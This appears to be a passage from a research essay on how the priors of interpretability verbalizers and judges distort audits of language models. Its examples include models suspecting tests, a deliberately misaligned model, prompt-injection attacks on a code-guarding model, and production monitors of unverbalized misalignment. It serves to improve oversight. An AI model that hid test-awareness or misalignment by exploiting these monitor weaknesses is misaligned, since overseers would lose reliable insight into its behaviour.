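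That 1% is the rate at which the verbalizer and the judge together produce false accusations, measured directly, without a chain. Even a rate this low matters when inventions are rare. If 2% of transcripts contained an invention and the method caught half of them, about half of its accusations would be false.

### Questions and judges that bring their own answer

The wording of a question can raise an activation oracle's prior. For example, an oracle might have a 5% prior for suspicion when asked what the model is thinking about, and a 30% prior when asked whether the model suspects a test. The same cue in the same activation would then give a posterior of 19% for the first question and 66% for the second.

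Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this as a reason to put more weight on unprompted descriptions. If they had asked an oracle whether the model thought the Opus user was Russian, the oracle could have guessed a plausible answer. The oracles they trained also confidently invented reasons. For a query about bypassing electronic locks, one gave an explanation about making a brand name memorable. The researchers found such inventions harder to recognise than an NLA's, because the oracle can base its story on the question.

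Overseers who need to ask a specific question can measure how it affects the oracle's answers. They can ask it about activations from texts where the answer is known to be no, and compare the rate of "yes" with the rate on the transcripts under investigation. They can also ask the reverse question, whether the model believes it is dealing with a real user, and if the oracle answers yes to both, it is responding to the wording.

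Auditors also have priors. In the audit of the misaligned Haiku, agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the pretraining documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to the agents' expectation that misalignment comes from later training. Agents with access to all the data mostly searched the data from later training, but the Oxford paper was among the pretraining documents.

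If an auditor shares the explainer's expectations, its agreement adds little evidence. In the example with a 2% base rate, one cue raises the probability to 8.4%. Suppose a judge model then reads the description and agrees that the target suspects a test. An overseer who treats this as a second independent cue of the same strength multiplies the odds by 4.5 again and arrives at 29%. But if the judge agreed only because it had read the description and shares the explainer's expectations, the probability should stay at 8.4%. This could easily happen in practice, because for the Opus 4.6 NLA, one Claude model wrote the warm-start guesses, another was the target, and others graded the descriptions.

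Karvonen and colleagues tested how much an auditor could have guessed without the NLA. They described four behaviours from the NLA case studies, including the foreign-language answers and the ignored tool result, without giving the causes. They asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, both trained before the case studies appeared, for their five best hypotheses. For each behaviour, the cause the NLA had suggested was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the ignored tool result, it was the first guess all 20 times.

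The people who wrote those descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier. An obvious hypothesis can also be correct, as the training data showed for the foreign-language answers. But if a model can guess the cause without seeing any activations, a verbalizer could have guessed it too, so finding that cause in the verbalizer's description is weak evidence. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about suspicion of tests and reasoning about graders, which auditors are looking for from the start.

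The grader's question can also produce a finding by itself. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, a judge read NLA explanations for signs of an attack on a model that had been told to protect an access code. It said yes at 68% to 86% of positions, and less often inside the attacks than outside them. The explanations mentioned protecting a code even when the model was just following its instructions, and the judge counted this as a sign of attack. With a different set of attacks, hidden in the middle of ordinary data, the judge said yes 13 to 66 times as often inside the attack as elsewhere in the transcript. Comparing the rates inside and outside the attacks showed that the question was flawed, while an overseer who looked only at the overall rate would have concluded that the model was under constant attack.

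### Rewarding claims that a judge can check

Bazzani and Mossing tried the most direct remedy so far, adding factuality training at the end of an NLA's training. Claude Opus 4.8 scores each description's accuracy from 1 to 9, given the text up to the activation and four sampled continuations. The training adds this score to the reconstruction reward, weighted to account for about half of the variation in the total. In the earlier formula for the trained verbalizer, two descriptions that are equally good for reconstruction now get different rewards if one of them is false, so the choice between them no longer depends only on the warm start.

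Descriptions became much vaguer when the judge was used from the start. For a notice about a Korean language programme, an ordinary NLA's description included an invented Berkeley student organisation and an invented club at Loyola Chicago. With the judge used throughout, the description referred to an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which avoids these errors by giving very little detail. When the judge was used for only the last 50 iterations, descriptions became just slightly vaguer, though the NLA also got worse at detecting concepts that researchers had added to the activations.

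Factuality training doesn't directly penalise false claims about suspicion. The judge is instructed to neither reward nor penalise claims it can't check, including claims about the model's inner state, so it penalises a false statement about the Joseon annals but not a false statement that the model suspects a test. The same instructions give the lowest score to descriptions that are mostly invented, wrong or uncheckable, so the training may teach the verbalizer to make fewer statements about inner states, whether or not they are true. An overseer who found less suspicion after factuality training couldn't tell whether the verbalizer was making fewer false claims or just saying less about inner states.

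To test these claims, researchers would need cases where they know the target's state independently. The tasks with missing information come close, and so do CHIVE's experiments, which Karvonen and colleagues suggest using to train interpretability tools.

### Which conclusions are most exposed

The conclusions that overseers draw from a verbalizer differ in how much they depend on its prior. The table puts the most exposed first.

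| Conclusion | Example | What the prior can do | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quoted detail | The text cites a particular book | Supply the whole claim | Compare with the text; if that is impossible, disregard the detail |
| An absolute rate | The model suspects a test in 20% of transcripts | Set the level | Measure false alarms on similar texts where the answer is known |
| A contrast | More suspicion in exams than in real use | Change the size, or create a contrast if the prior differs between the conditions | Change what the target has reason to believe and keep the format fixed |
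| A hypothesis confirmed independently | Faulty training data caused the foreign-language answers | Influence which hypotheses people check | Use a method that doesn't rely on the verbalizer's text |

If auditors compare Opus 4.6 with a later model, each with its own NLA, the two verbalizers may have different priors, so a difference between the models is as exposed to the prior as an absolute rate. The same is true of comparing one model before and after its NLA is retrained. Contrasts within a single transcript, such as between hidden attacks and the data around them, are the safest because the verbalizer and most of the context stay the same.

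Independent confirmation can test a hypothesis only after somebody has thought of it, so it doesn't help find explanations that never come up because neither the verbalizer nor the auditor expects them. A search that starts from NLA descriptions may therefore produce only true findings and still give a misleading picture of what is wrong with a model.

These differences matter more as laboratories depend more on such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors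 based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An investigator can treat a description as a lead and look for confirmation in the training data or by changing the prompt. A monitor has to decide from the description itself whether to raise an alarm, so the verbalizer's prior affects its absolute alarm rate. Measuring false alarms on harmless traffic would show by how much, but the measurement has to be repeated for each kind of traffic and each new version of the verbalizer, since the prior can change with either.
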